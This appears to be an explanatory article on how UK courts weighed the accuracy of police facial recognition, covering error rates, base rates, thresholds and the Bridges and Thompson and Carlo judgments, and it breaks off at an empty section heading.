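# Error rates in court: how judges have examined the accuracy of deployed AI and matching systems

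## Error rates, base rates and the ways they reach a court

Automated matching systems compare a person, an image or a claim with stored records and report possible matches. Police forces use them to look for wanted people in crowds or to identify faces on CCTV. Welfare agencies use related software to flag possibly fraudulent claims, border authorities use it to screen air passengers, and some criminal courts consult scores that estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. All of these systems make mistakes. When someone who was wrongly flagged goes to court, or a campaign group challenges a whole scheme, the judge usually needs some idea of how often the mistakes happen.

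An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by some total (the denominator). Arguments tend to focus on the number of mistakes, but the choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look alarming or trivial.

Facial recognition has some of the best-documented accuracy figures. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, the software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others on file, giving each comparison a similarity score. Live facial recognition does this to people as they walk past a camera, comparing them with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to compare a still image with a database, such as Britain's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records.

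### Four outcomes and three rates

A passer-by is either on the watchlist or not, and the system either raises an alert or doesn't. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| No alert | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three rates come out of these four counts:

- False positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of unlisted people whom the system flags.
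- False negative rate = FN ÷ (FN + TP), the share of listed people whom the system misses.
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.

The false positive rate and the false negative rate each use counts from a single column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which includes counts from both columns. The base rate is the share of people in the crowd who are listed, (TP + FN) ÷ everyone. If ten times as many listed people walk past, precision rises but the two error rates stay the same.

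Different fields use different names for these rates. Statisticians use sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). Biometrics testers, who test searches against lists, use the true positive identification rate and the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), guidance for forces in England and Wales, calls the corresponding rates the "true recognition rate" and the "false alert rate". The College divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, listed or not, which hardly changes the figure when almost nobody in the crowd is on the list. It also defines accuracy as these two rates only, so a force can report its "accuracy" in full without giving its precision.

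### Thresholds

The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. The system's owner sets it to implement a policy, according to a lecture slide by Grother, who has long worked on face recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A facial recognition system usually gives a higher similarity score to two photographs of the same person than to photographs of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. A wanted man looking down at his phone may score lower against his own custody picture than a stranger who resembles him. Any alert threshold low enough to catch the man would then also flag the stranger. Better software or better pictures can reduce the overlap, but for a given algorithm and set of pictures, raising the threshold reduces false alerts and increases missed matches, while lowering it does the reverse.

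The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures the trade-off between correct matches and false alerts for one product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 recruits (actors, extras and some police cadets) with barcoded badges, so that testers could log each time they walked past. The laboratory used the software to compare faces in the video with about 180,000 custody photographs. It added the recruits' pictures to measure how often the software recognised them, and left those pictures out to measure false alerts.

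| Threshold | Listed people caught | False alerts, list of 180,000 | False alerts expected, list of 18,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 |

The last column deserves some caution. The laboratory calculated it by dividing the result for a list of 180,000 by ten, without testing a list of 18,000. At threshold 55, the result for 180,000 consists of seven false alerts set off by three recruits, so one more look-alike among the recruits could have changed the figure a good deal.

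Dividing by ten relies on the model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Most algorithms search a list by comparing the new face with every stored face. If a comparison of two strangers has a small chance m of a false match, then the chance of at least one false match on a list of N faces is 1 − (1 − m)^N. This is close to N × m while that product stays small, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. A rate of 1 in 5,700 on a list of 18,000 implies about one false match per hundred million pairs of strangers. Run against 16.5 million faces, the same software would return somebody in about one of every seven searches for a person who isn't on the list. NIST adds that a significant minority of algorithms don't follow this rule, some because they adjust their highest scores so that list size makes no difference. The effect of list size on those algorithms has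 to be measured by testing. For any algorithm, a false positive figure is close to useless without its threshold and list size.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 90% of listed people and raises a false alert for 1 in 5,000 of the others, which is close to the laboratory's result for threshold 55 and a watchlist of 18,000.

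The system catches 18 of the 20 listed people and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 99,980. Officers therefore receive about 38 alerts, 18 of them correct, so precision is 18 ÷ 38, or 47%. An officer who acts on an alert is slightly more likely to stop the wrong person than the right one.

If 200 listed people walk past instead, the same software catches 180 of them and still produces about 20 false alerts among the other 99,800 people. Its precision is then 180 ÷ 200, or 90%.

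In general, with base rate b, share of listed people caught r, and false positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the example's rates, correct and false alerts are equal in number when about one passer-by in 4,500 is on the list. When the proportion is lower, most alerts are wrong. The College of Policing's guidance, which the laboratory cites, suggests a false positive identification rate under 1 in 1,000 in most operational scenarios. At that limit, a system scanning the first crowd would produce about 100 false alerts alongside its 18 correct ones, and precision would fall to 15%.

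Precision varies as much in real deployments as in the invented ones. In a pilot at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras and there was also one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Croydon operation also led to 37 arrests for breaches of court-imposed conditions, in addition to other arrests. The false alert rates were nearly the same, but precision was zero at the stations and, if those 37 arrests each followed a correct alert, above 97% in Croydon.

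The base rate depends mostly on whom the police put on the watchlist and where they park the van. For given error rates, a lower base rate always means lower precision, and figures about the software alone cannot show by how much. The number of false positives is the false positive rate times the size of the crowd, so it stays small even for millions of people if the rate is low enough. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating as a general rule that algorithmic mass surveillance is bound to produce a high number of false positives even when it is extremely accurate.

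### "Accuracy" without a denominator

A single accuracy figure usually means correct results divided by all results. In the first crowd above, the system gets 99,978 people out of 100,000 right, so it is 99.978% accurate. With the camera off, it would miss all 20 listed people but wrongly flag no one, and its accuracy would rise to 99.98%.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the standard guide to science for the US federal courts, gives judges a similar warning. It describes a manufacturer that advertised a home pregnancy test as 99.5% accurate because it had made one error in 200 tests. But 198 of the 200 women were pregnant, so the company had almost no evidence about false positives. The manual also describes an experiment in which firearms examiners compared cartridge cases. They gave a definite answer in 75 comparisons, all of them correct, and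 called another 157 inconclusive. Their accuracy is 100% if the inconclusive results are left out and 32% if they are counted in the total. Experts still disagree about which figure is right.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database on the same recruits. When the person's picture was in the database, the software ranked it top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. That figure doesn't apply to searches for people who aren't in the database, which always return a list of wrong people if no threshold is set.

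The same errors can produce two very different error rates, both of them fair. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and that its false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts were about one in 200 of all alerts, which is the rate that matters to someone an officer has just stopped. The 0.0003% figure divides the same ten errors by the more than three million faces scanned, a total given in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and is more relevant to someone deciding whether to walk down a street where the system is in use.

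A laboratory test uses people whose identity the testers know, so it can count misses as well as false alerts, but its conditions can be unrealistic. The recruits in the 2022 footage were told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, and all the filming days were bright and sunny. An operational record covers real crowds but can't count every miss. One row of the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers six hours in Ilford on 6 January, with a watchlist of 16,843, a threshold of 0.64, an estimated 18,285 faces and 12 alerts, all true. The log has no column for listed people who walked by unnoticed, because nobody knows they were there. Forces can measure misses by putting officers on a special test watchlist and planting them in the crowd. A day without false alerts also doesn't show that the false alert rate is zero. By the usual statistical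 rule of thumb, no false alerts in 18,285 faces is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 6,000.

An average can also hide a demographic differential, a difference in error rates between groups such as sexes, ages or ethnicities. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people outside the database returned someone. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. It is hard to decide which rate should be equal across groups, because an imperfect system generally can't equalise precision and both error rates at once when base rates differ.

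### Scores, probabilities and the transposition fallacy

A similarity score of 0.80, or "80%", does not mean an 80% chance that the match is right. The score describes how alike an algorithm finds two pictures, on a scale that its developer chose. In its NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) the institute warns that score magnitudes are native to each algorithm and not comparable across them, and that bigger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar-looking people. The laboratory's two tests bear this out. Against the same stock of custody photographs, Corsight's software gave no false alerts at 63, while Cognitec's returned somebody in 32.6% of searches for absent people at 0.70. (The Corsight test used video and the Cognitec one still photographs, so this isn't a contest between the products.)

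The Cognitec figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a match at a threshold of 0.80 (80%) is correct. At that threshold, the software finds 99.0% of people who are in the database and returns someone for 2.7% of people who aren't. If half the suspects investigators search for are in the database, about 97% of the searches that return someone have found the right person. If only one suspect in a hundred is in the database, the figure at the same threshold is about 27%.

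A score also can't stand in for strength of evidence because what it proves depends on how common the face's features are, which forensic statisticians call typicality. A high score against a face that resembles many others proves less than the same score against an unusual one. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, tested this with simulated populations, where the correct answer is known. Methods that measured strength of evidence from similarity alone gave inadequate results; a usable method also had to account for how typical the features were in the relevant population.

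This measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the two samples share a source divided by its probability if they don't. For the camera in the worked example, an alert is 90% probable for a listed person and 0.02% probable for anyone else, so the ratio is 4,500. Multiplying the odds before the alert by that ratio gives the odds after it. Before the alert, the odds that a given passer-by is on the list are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. After it, they are about 0.9 to 1, which is the 47% probability calculated earlier.

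The prosecutor's fallacy, which statisticians call the transposition fallacy, is the mistake of treating the chance that the system flags an innocent person as the chance that a flagged person is innocent. In the example, the first is 0.02% and the second is 53%. The argument "The system wrongly flags only one person in 5,000, so there is only one chance in 5,000 that this is the wrong man" understates the chance of a wrong match by a factor of more than 2,500, though it sounds like a restatement of the error rate. The University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions*, a text on forensic statistics, uses the example of a medical test that is right for 95% of ill people and 95% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test and 1% of them are ill, 95 ill people and 495 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 16% chance of being ill.

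The National Academies cite US Supreme Court opinions that mistake the probability of a result arising if only chance were at work for the probability that chance explains the result.

Dismissing the alert because the figure is only 47% would also be a mistake, since the alert has raised the chance that the person is a true match from one in 5,000 to nearly one in two. That is still not enough to justify an arrest. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, treats the results of both automated face searches and human face comparisons as investigative leads, and says police should complete other inquiries before an arrest.

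### How error rates come before a judge

Litigants bring these numbers to court by several routes, and the route affects which number matters. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and where privacy or other fundamental rights are at stake it may weigh the intrusion on everyone scanned against the benefit. Error counts for the whole crowd are useful for that purpose. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. In equality law, the relevant figures are error rates broken down by group. The UK's Public Sector Equality Duty obliges public authorities to have due regard to equality in what they do, and the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* refers to it in explaining the government's response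 to the laboratory's findings. In a criminal case, the defence may seek disclosure of how the software picked out the accused, including the score, the other candidates and any test results, because a jury needs to know how likely this particular match is to be wrong. Separately, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. American federal judges may consider a technique's known or potential rate of error, which usually means a laboratory figure. Finally, people harmed by a wrong decision can sue for damages. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a study of police photo lineups, cites several such claims over false facial recognition matches, including one in Florida and more than one against the Detroit police. These claimants don't need statistics to show that the system erred, but the error rate becomes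 relevant when the court asks whether the police had good reason to rely on the match.

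## Bridges v South Wales Police: the missing count of faces scanned

In October 2018, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, applied for judicial review of South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition. Lawyers in the case told the judges that no court in the world had considered the technology before. Bridges wasn't on any watchlist, and no officer had stopped him because of an alert. He objected to the police scanning his face at all. He also argued that the force had never found out whether its software made more mistakes with women and with people from ethnic minorities.

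In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force responded to the argument about mistakes with a count of its alerts. Three Court of Appeal judges found that the count couldn't settle the question, because nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. They held that the force should have tried to answer it another way.

### The deployments

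South Wales Police ran the leading British trial of live facial recognition, partly funded by the Home Office, using NEC's NeoFace Watch software. The force used it at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019, including rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis festival. It mounted the cameras on vans and poles and drew its watchlists mostly from custody photographs. When the software reported a possible match, an operator compared the two pictures and decided whether to send officers to speak to the person. The software immediately deleted the facial data of anyone it did not match.

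The police first used the system on a large scale at the 2017 Champions League final. About 170,000 people were in Cardiff, and 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. The chief constable said the police hadn't wrongly arrested anyone.

Bridges complained about two later deployments. On 21 December 2017 a police van stood for eight hours on Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, with 919 people on its watchlists. There were ten alerts, eight of them correct, and two arrests. On 27 March 2018 the cameras pointed at the entrance to a defence exhibition, with 514 people on the watchlists. The only alert correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no action against her. Nine of the 11 alerts on the two days were correct, a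 far higher share than in the trial as a whole.

The force could not say whether either camera had scanned Bridges because it no longer had the footage or the facial data. It accepted his presence so that the judges could decide the legal questions.

### The first judgment and the 290 alerts

In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), High Court judges Haddon-Cave and Swift dismissed the claim on every ground. They found that the intrusion on Bridges's privacy was slight and the benefit was real, because while trialling the technology the police had arrested or otherwise dealt with 37 people they hadn't been able to find by existing methods. The judges didn't use an error rate in this part of their reasoning, though they noted that neither deployment had led to a wrongful arrest.

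Error figures entered the case through the argument about the Public Sector Equality Duty. Dominic Edgell, a constable in the force's digital services division, reviewed the alerts from after the Champions League final until June 2018.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

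Edgell also classed 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

72% of alerts were wrong, a precision of 28%. These figures leave out the Champions League final, which alone produced more than eight times as many alerts. Leaving it out is arguably reasonable, because the force afterwards raised its threshold, used better watchlist photographs and changed its algorithm. If the final is included, using the BBC's numbers, about 91% of alerts were wrong.

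### A rough false alert rate

The 72% figure is a share of alerts, but calculating a false positive rate would require the number of people scanned, which the force didn't routinely record. The judges knew that about 21,500 faces were scanned at one rugby international and 44,500 over a weekend in Swansea. They also had an estimate of 500,000 faces for the roughly 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018 combined.

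Dividing 208 by 500,000 gives 0.04%, or one false alert for every 2,400 faces. But Edgell's alerts stop in June 2018 and the 500,000 estimate runs to the end of that year, so the denominator is too large and the rate during his period must have been higher. The estimate also seems to include faces scanned at the Champions League final. Adding the BBC's 2,297 false alerts from that event brings the rate to about 1 in 200, which still omits any false alerts from the second half of 2018. These rates are per face scanned, so someone who walked past twice counts twice.

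The force's operating procedures, which it published in November 2018, set a limit of one false alert in 1,000. The lower of those two estimates is well within that limit, while the higher is five times the limit.

A reader of the judgments could easily confuse the two kinds of rate. Both courts define the "false alarm rate" as the percentage of incorrect matches identified by the software, which sounds like the share of alerts that are wrong. But Haddon-Cave and Swift add that the threshold is commonly set so that this rate is 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, and those settings can't refer to the share of alerts that are wrong. Taken literally, the definition implies that at most one alert in a thousand would be wrong, when more than seven in ten were. Both courts also describe the similarity score as indicating the likelihood that two faces match, although it isn't a probability. The parties had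 agreed the technical description, so nobody corrected it.

### How solid the counts were

Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), a team at Cardiff University, had evaluated the same trial up to March 2018 in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. They sat in the vans, collected the system's output and went through the operators' logbooks. Their results for the main events vary greatly.

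| Event | Threshold | Alerts | Alerts that operators judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Champions League final, 2017 | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Autumn rugby internationals, 2017 | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Six Nations rugby, 2018 | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

The force began moving to a newer NEC algorithm at the boxing match. Edgell's 290 alerts therefore come from two algorithms and at least three thresholds, so the 72% share of false alerts is a combined figure that doesn't apply to any single setting of the system.

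The logbooks were also incomplete, with no clear operator verdict on about a quarter of all alerts. This probably explains some of the disagreement about the Champions League final, where Davies and colleagues count 78 correct alerts and the BBC's figures imply 173. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025) gives 2,554 false alerts at the final. That is the total of 2,632 alerts minus the 78 correct ones, so it counts every alert without a verdict as an error.

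An alert counted as "correct" if an operator in a van compared the two pictures and thought they matched. At the Six Nations games, operators accepted the matches for 22 people, but officers stopped seven of them and found that they had been misidentified. If those seven are counted as incorrect, at most 31% of the Six Nations alerts were correct.

### Why the alerts could not settle bias

In Edgell's figures, men set off more false alerts than women (124 against 84), but an alert on a woman was more likely to be wrong (82% against 66%).

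If equal numbers of men and women walked past the cameras, the software wrongly flagged women less often than men. A larger share of the alerts on women could still be wrong if fewer of the women walking past were on the watchlists. The 82% error rate among alerts on women is therefore weak evidence that the software was biased against them.

However, crowds at rugby and boxing matches probably weren't half female. The comparison between the sexes changes completely with the make-up of the crowd:

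| Women's share of faces scanned | Women's false positive rate relative to men's |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.7 times |
| 40% | about equal |
| 30% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.7 times |

The same 290 alerts could have come from software that does better with women than with men, or from software that does nearly three times worse with women. Nobody knew how many women and men the cameras had scanned, so there was no way to tell which was true. Edgell himself pointed out that his statistics covered only people who had generated an alert.

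The ethnicity figures have the same problem and are also very small. Edgell's percentages imply about five alerts, three of them false, on people outside the "white north European" category. Their false positive rate was the same as everyone else's if they made up 1.5% of the crowd and lower if they made up 5%, but three false alerts are far too few to establish that it was lower. The court also did not have the ethnic make-up of the watchlists, which affects how many look-alikes a passer-by can match.

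The evaluation also casts some doubt on the figure of five. Davies and colleagues counted 17 black or minority ethnic people among those matched, over a shorter period that excluded the Champions League final. They and Edgell may have used different categories or counted different people, such as passers-by in one case and people on the list in the other.

Edgell said the share of false alerts among women was high because many came from two women on the watchlists whom the supplier would call "lambs", people whose faces have such generic features that the software matches them with others far more often than usual. Davies and colleagues also found alerts concentrated on a few people. At the final, 15 people on the watchlists accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, mostly because their pictures were poor. Later, even with good custody photographs, one woman's picture produced ten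 false matches over two series of rugby games.

Lambs explain where the false alerts came from, and removing two pictures from a watchlist is an easy fix, but the presence of lambs doesn't rule out bias. If the software is worse at telling women's faces apart, one would expect more lambs among women, so the lambs could be a result of that bias. Two faces are too few to distinguish this from bad luck. Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University, said that doing so would take an extensive study of match scores for men and women, including those who set off no alert.

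Haddon-Cave and Swift quoted this criticism and suggested that the force might wish to consider investigating further, but they held that it had done its duty. They found no firm evidence that this software discriminated and said Bridges's contention had an "air of unreality".

### The secret training data

Jain also pointed to the training data, the large set of example photographs from which an algorithm learns to compare faces. If a group is under-represented in that data, the algorithm may produce more false alerts or more misses for people in that group. Jain said the force would need to know at least how many men and women, and how many people of different races, were in the training data before it could tell whether the system was biased.

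The force didn't know. Its witness on this was Paul Roberts, who ran facial recognition products for an NEC subsidiary. He said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world, and that the company took great care and spent a lot to ensure this. He wouldn't release the exact composition, scale or sources because they were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that these assurances weren't enough to establish that the algorithm was unbiased, but accepted that without the data he couldn't say it was biased.

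Bridges's lawyers added in the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (Squires, Wills and Goulding, 2020) that the force didn't appear to have asked in its contract for access to the data, even in confidence.

The Court of Appeal refused to choose between the experts. Courts don't usually resolve technical disputes in judicial review, and the judges thought it even less appropriate to do so on appeal. They didn't need to know which expert was right, because both sides' evidence showed that the force had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent verification. The judges said that NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but that it didn't allow a public authority to discharge its own non-delegable duty. They also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the lawsuit, not to comply with the duty.

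Jain probably overstated the importance of the training data, because the balance of a training set doesn't establish whether the software's error rates are equal across groups. A laboratory test of the finished software, such as the National Physical Laboratory's in 2023, measures each group's error rates directly, without requiring the supplier to disclose any training data. The court's reference to independent verification could include this kind of test.

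### A duty to find out

The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 covers the need to eliminate discrimination, but it is a duty about process. Bridges had to show that the force hadn't taken reasonable steps to learn whether the software might discriminate. He didn't have to prove that it did, and he didn't allege it.

The force's written assessment dated from April 2017. Squires and colleagues complained that officers had asked whether the system could affect people differently by race and answered that it couldn't, because facial recognition "does not define race". That answer covers deliberate targeting of a group but not indirect discrimination, which here would mean software that treats everyone by the same procedure but makes more mistakes with some people. At the appeal hearing, Bridges's barrister concentrated on the force's failure to look into this in the years since,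 as the duty doesn't end when a project starts.

The two courts disagreed about whether the force had to look for evidence of bias without a specific reason to suspect NeoFace Watch. Haddon-Cave and Swift held that the force had no such reason in 2017 and didn't have to seek information on a mere possibility. The Court of Appeal said that this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to stop authorities from inadvertently overlooking such information. If the relevant material isn't available, the authority must normally acquire it. Existing evidence that facial recognition programs in general could be biased was enough to require the force to ask about its own.

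The duty requires an authority to make reasonable enquiries, not to do the impossible. The judges didn't name an error rate, a sample size or a tolerable gap between groups. Under the principles they applied, an authority that has investigated properly can decide how much weight to give its findings. A police force could therefore find that error rates differ between demographic groups and still comply with the duty, although a separate discrimination claim might then follow.

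The force argued that it had done enough, partly because no officer approaches anyone until an operator has agreed with the software. Haddon-Cave and Swift called this check an important failsafe. The Court of Appeal replied that the check had no bearing on whether the force had gathered information about bias, and that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about eyewitness identification. Records from the force's own trial of the software support the court's point about human error. Besides the seven mistaken stops at the Six Nations, one of the two false alerts on Queen Street seems to have got past the operator, since the judgments record that there was no intervention in the other.

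The Court of Appeal accepted Bridges's argument that Edgell's review had used the wrong set of statistics. Checking the software for bias in this way required the sex and ethnicity of everyone scanned, but the system had deleted that data. The force's barrister said the data was unavailable precisely because deleting it protects people's privacy. The judges agreed, but held that the software might still have an inbuilt bias, "which needs to be tested". They also noted that Edgell wasn't an expert on the software.

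Privacy and measurement conflicted less than that exchange suggests. Faces can be counted without being stored. NEC built a counter called Flow for this purpose, and the force had it running in one van at rugby matches in November 2017. Breaking the count down by sex and ethnicity is harder. The force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, so someone could in principle have sampled footage from each event to estimate the make-up of the crowd. But officers would have had to study passers-by who were of no interest to them, and sorting people by appearance is error-prone. A test with volunteers avoids both problems.

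Haddon-Cave and Swift had also given the force some leeway because it was running a trial and kept its results under review. The Court of Appeal held that the duty is the same in a trial and may matter even more then, because that is when an authority ought to be collecting the information.

### What the force lost

Bridges won on three of his five grounds, including the equality duty. The Court of Appeal also held that the legal rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It found the force's data protection assessment defective because the force had written it on the assumption that there was no infringement of the right to privacy.

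Bridges lost his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. His lawyers had wanted the judges to weigh the intrusion on everyone scanned, but the judges compared the potentially great benefits with the minor effect on Bridges alone. The number of people scanned therefore didn't count against the force on privacy, although the lack of that number had undermined its evidence on bias. The judges also rejected his complaint that the lower court should have ruled on a separate data protection policy document.

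The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The judges didn't ban the technology, award damages or order a test. They said they hoped that every force planning to use it would do everything reasonable to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias. The court noted in its press summary, *The Queen (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), that there was no clear evidence of such bias in this software and that the force would not appeal.

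South Wales Police continued to use facial recognition, with newer NEC software. Biometric Update reported that false alerts had fallen to zero by 2022 and that the force deployed the system 16 times between January and August 2025. The improvement since 2017 is probably real, but a total of zero false alerts is hard to interpret without the number of faces scanned.

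## Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police: a laboratory test nobody contested

In April 2026 the High Court ruled on a second British challenge to live facial recognition, this one in London. The police had the kind of evidence that South Wales Police had lacked in Bridges. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the software and found no statistically significant difference in errors between ethnic groups at the settings the police used. The claimants didn't dispute this. Nobody referred the judges to the text of the laboratory's report, whose finding about false matches depends on seven people.

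### The stop at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols parts of London to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge station, and the police stopped him after the software matched him with a man on the watchlist. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) explains that the man was Thompson's brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

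Although the officers doubted they had the right man, they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. South West Londoner, a local news site, reported that the stop lasted 30 minutes.

### Why accuracy was not in dispute

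Thompson sued in May 2024 together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the stop had breached his right to privacy because the force's policy put too few limits on whom officers could add to a watchlist and where they could put the cameras. Bridges had won on the same argument. After a review, the force replaced the policy on 11 September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. In return, the claimants dropped their claim about the stop and continued only with a challenge to the wording of the new policy.

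Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Among other things, this means the rules must be clear enough to prevent officers from making arbitrary decisions. Error rates have almost no bearing on this test, so a force with a precise policy could pass it even if most of its alerts were wrong.

Accuracy would have mattered more if the claimants had argued that the scanning was disproportionate, but they told the court they were not making that argument. They may have thought it hopeless because in Bridges the Court of Appeal had called the effect on an innocent passer-by negligible and had refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned. The claimants also left out the equality duty, on which the claimant in Bridges had won, perhaps because the force could now cite a laboratory test.

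Holgate and Farbey found the policy clear enough. It allows cameras in crime and missing-person hotspots, around major events and critical infrastructure, and where the police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. It also lists who may go on each kind of watchlist and requires a senior officer to decide that each deployment is proportionate.

The claimants' statistics concerned how much of London the cameras could cover, rather than the system's accuracy. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, first estimated that the force could put cameras in 85% of its area, then 62% after he counted only roads and paths. The force's own figure was 7.6%. Part of the gap comes from different denominators. Utley's later figure is a share of London's roads and paths, while the force seems to have divided by the whole of London, including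 the Thames and back gardens. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, no percentage could settle whether the policy was lawful, because a policy covering most of London could be lawful and one covering a small part could be unlawful.

Race came up only in relation to where police used the software. Dan Squires, the claimants' barrister, argued that officers' freedom to choose sites might lead them to use it disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect would fail the legal test, but said Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. He did not argue that the software made more mistakes with Black people.

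### The laboratory's test

The judges still briefly addressed accuracy, quoting the laboratory's false alert rates at a threshold of 0.60, which were 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 and 1 in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. The figures come from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which tested NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

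Mansfield's team gathered the 2022 street footage that the laboratory later reused to test Corsight's software, and both tests used the same method. In the Mansfield test, 405 people recruited for the study made about 4,000 recorded passes at four deployments in London's West End and one in Cardiff. None of them was on the police's own watchlist, so officers had no reason to stop them. The test list held about 178,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

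| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts, list of 178,000 | Estimate, list of 10,000 | Estimate, list of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |

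The judges' figures come from the row with looser face detection, which makes the software process more faces, including poorer-quality ones. That setting produced 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes. The rates for lists of 10,000 and 1,000 were again calculated by scaling down the measured rate.

The threshold and list sizes in the judgment differ from those the force used under the policy being challenged. Its threshold had been 0.64 since July 2024, and its watchlists averaged 15,537 people in the policy's first eight months. The test produced no false alerts at 0.64, so on this point the judges' figures made the force look worse. But the software recognised only 79% of listed people at 0.64, against 85% at 0.60 with the same detection settings. Holgate and Farbey noted that a higher threshold lowers the risk of a false alert, but they gave no figure for the wanted people the system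 misses.

They also mistook a similarity score for a probability, as the judges in Bridges had, by describing the threshold as "indicating the required likelihood of a positive match".

The test barely measures the risk of being mistaken for a look-alike brother, as in Thompson's case, because nearly all of its comparisons are between strangers. The recruits happened to include a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared, as high as two pictures of the same person. A pair of non-identical twins scored no higher than strangers usually do. Two pairs are far too few to estimate a rate, but a man with a look-alike brother on the watchlist faces a much higher risk of a false match than 1 in 6,000.

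### Seven people

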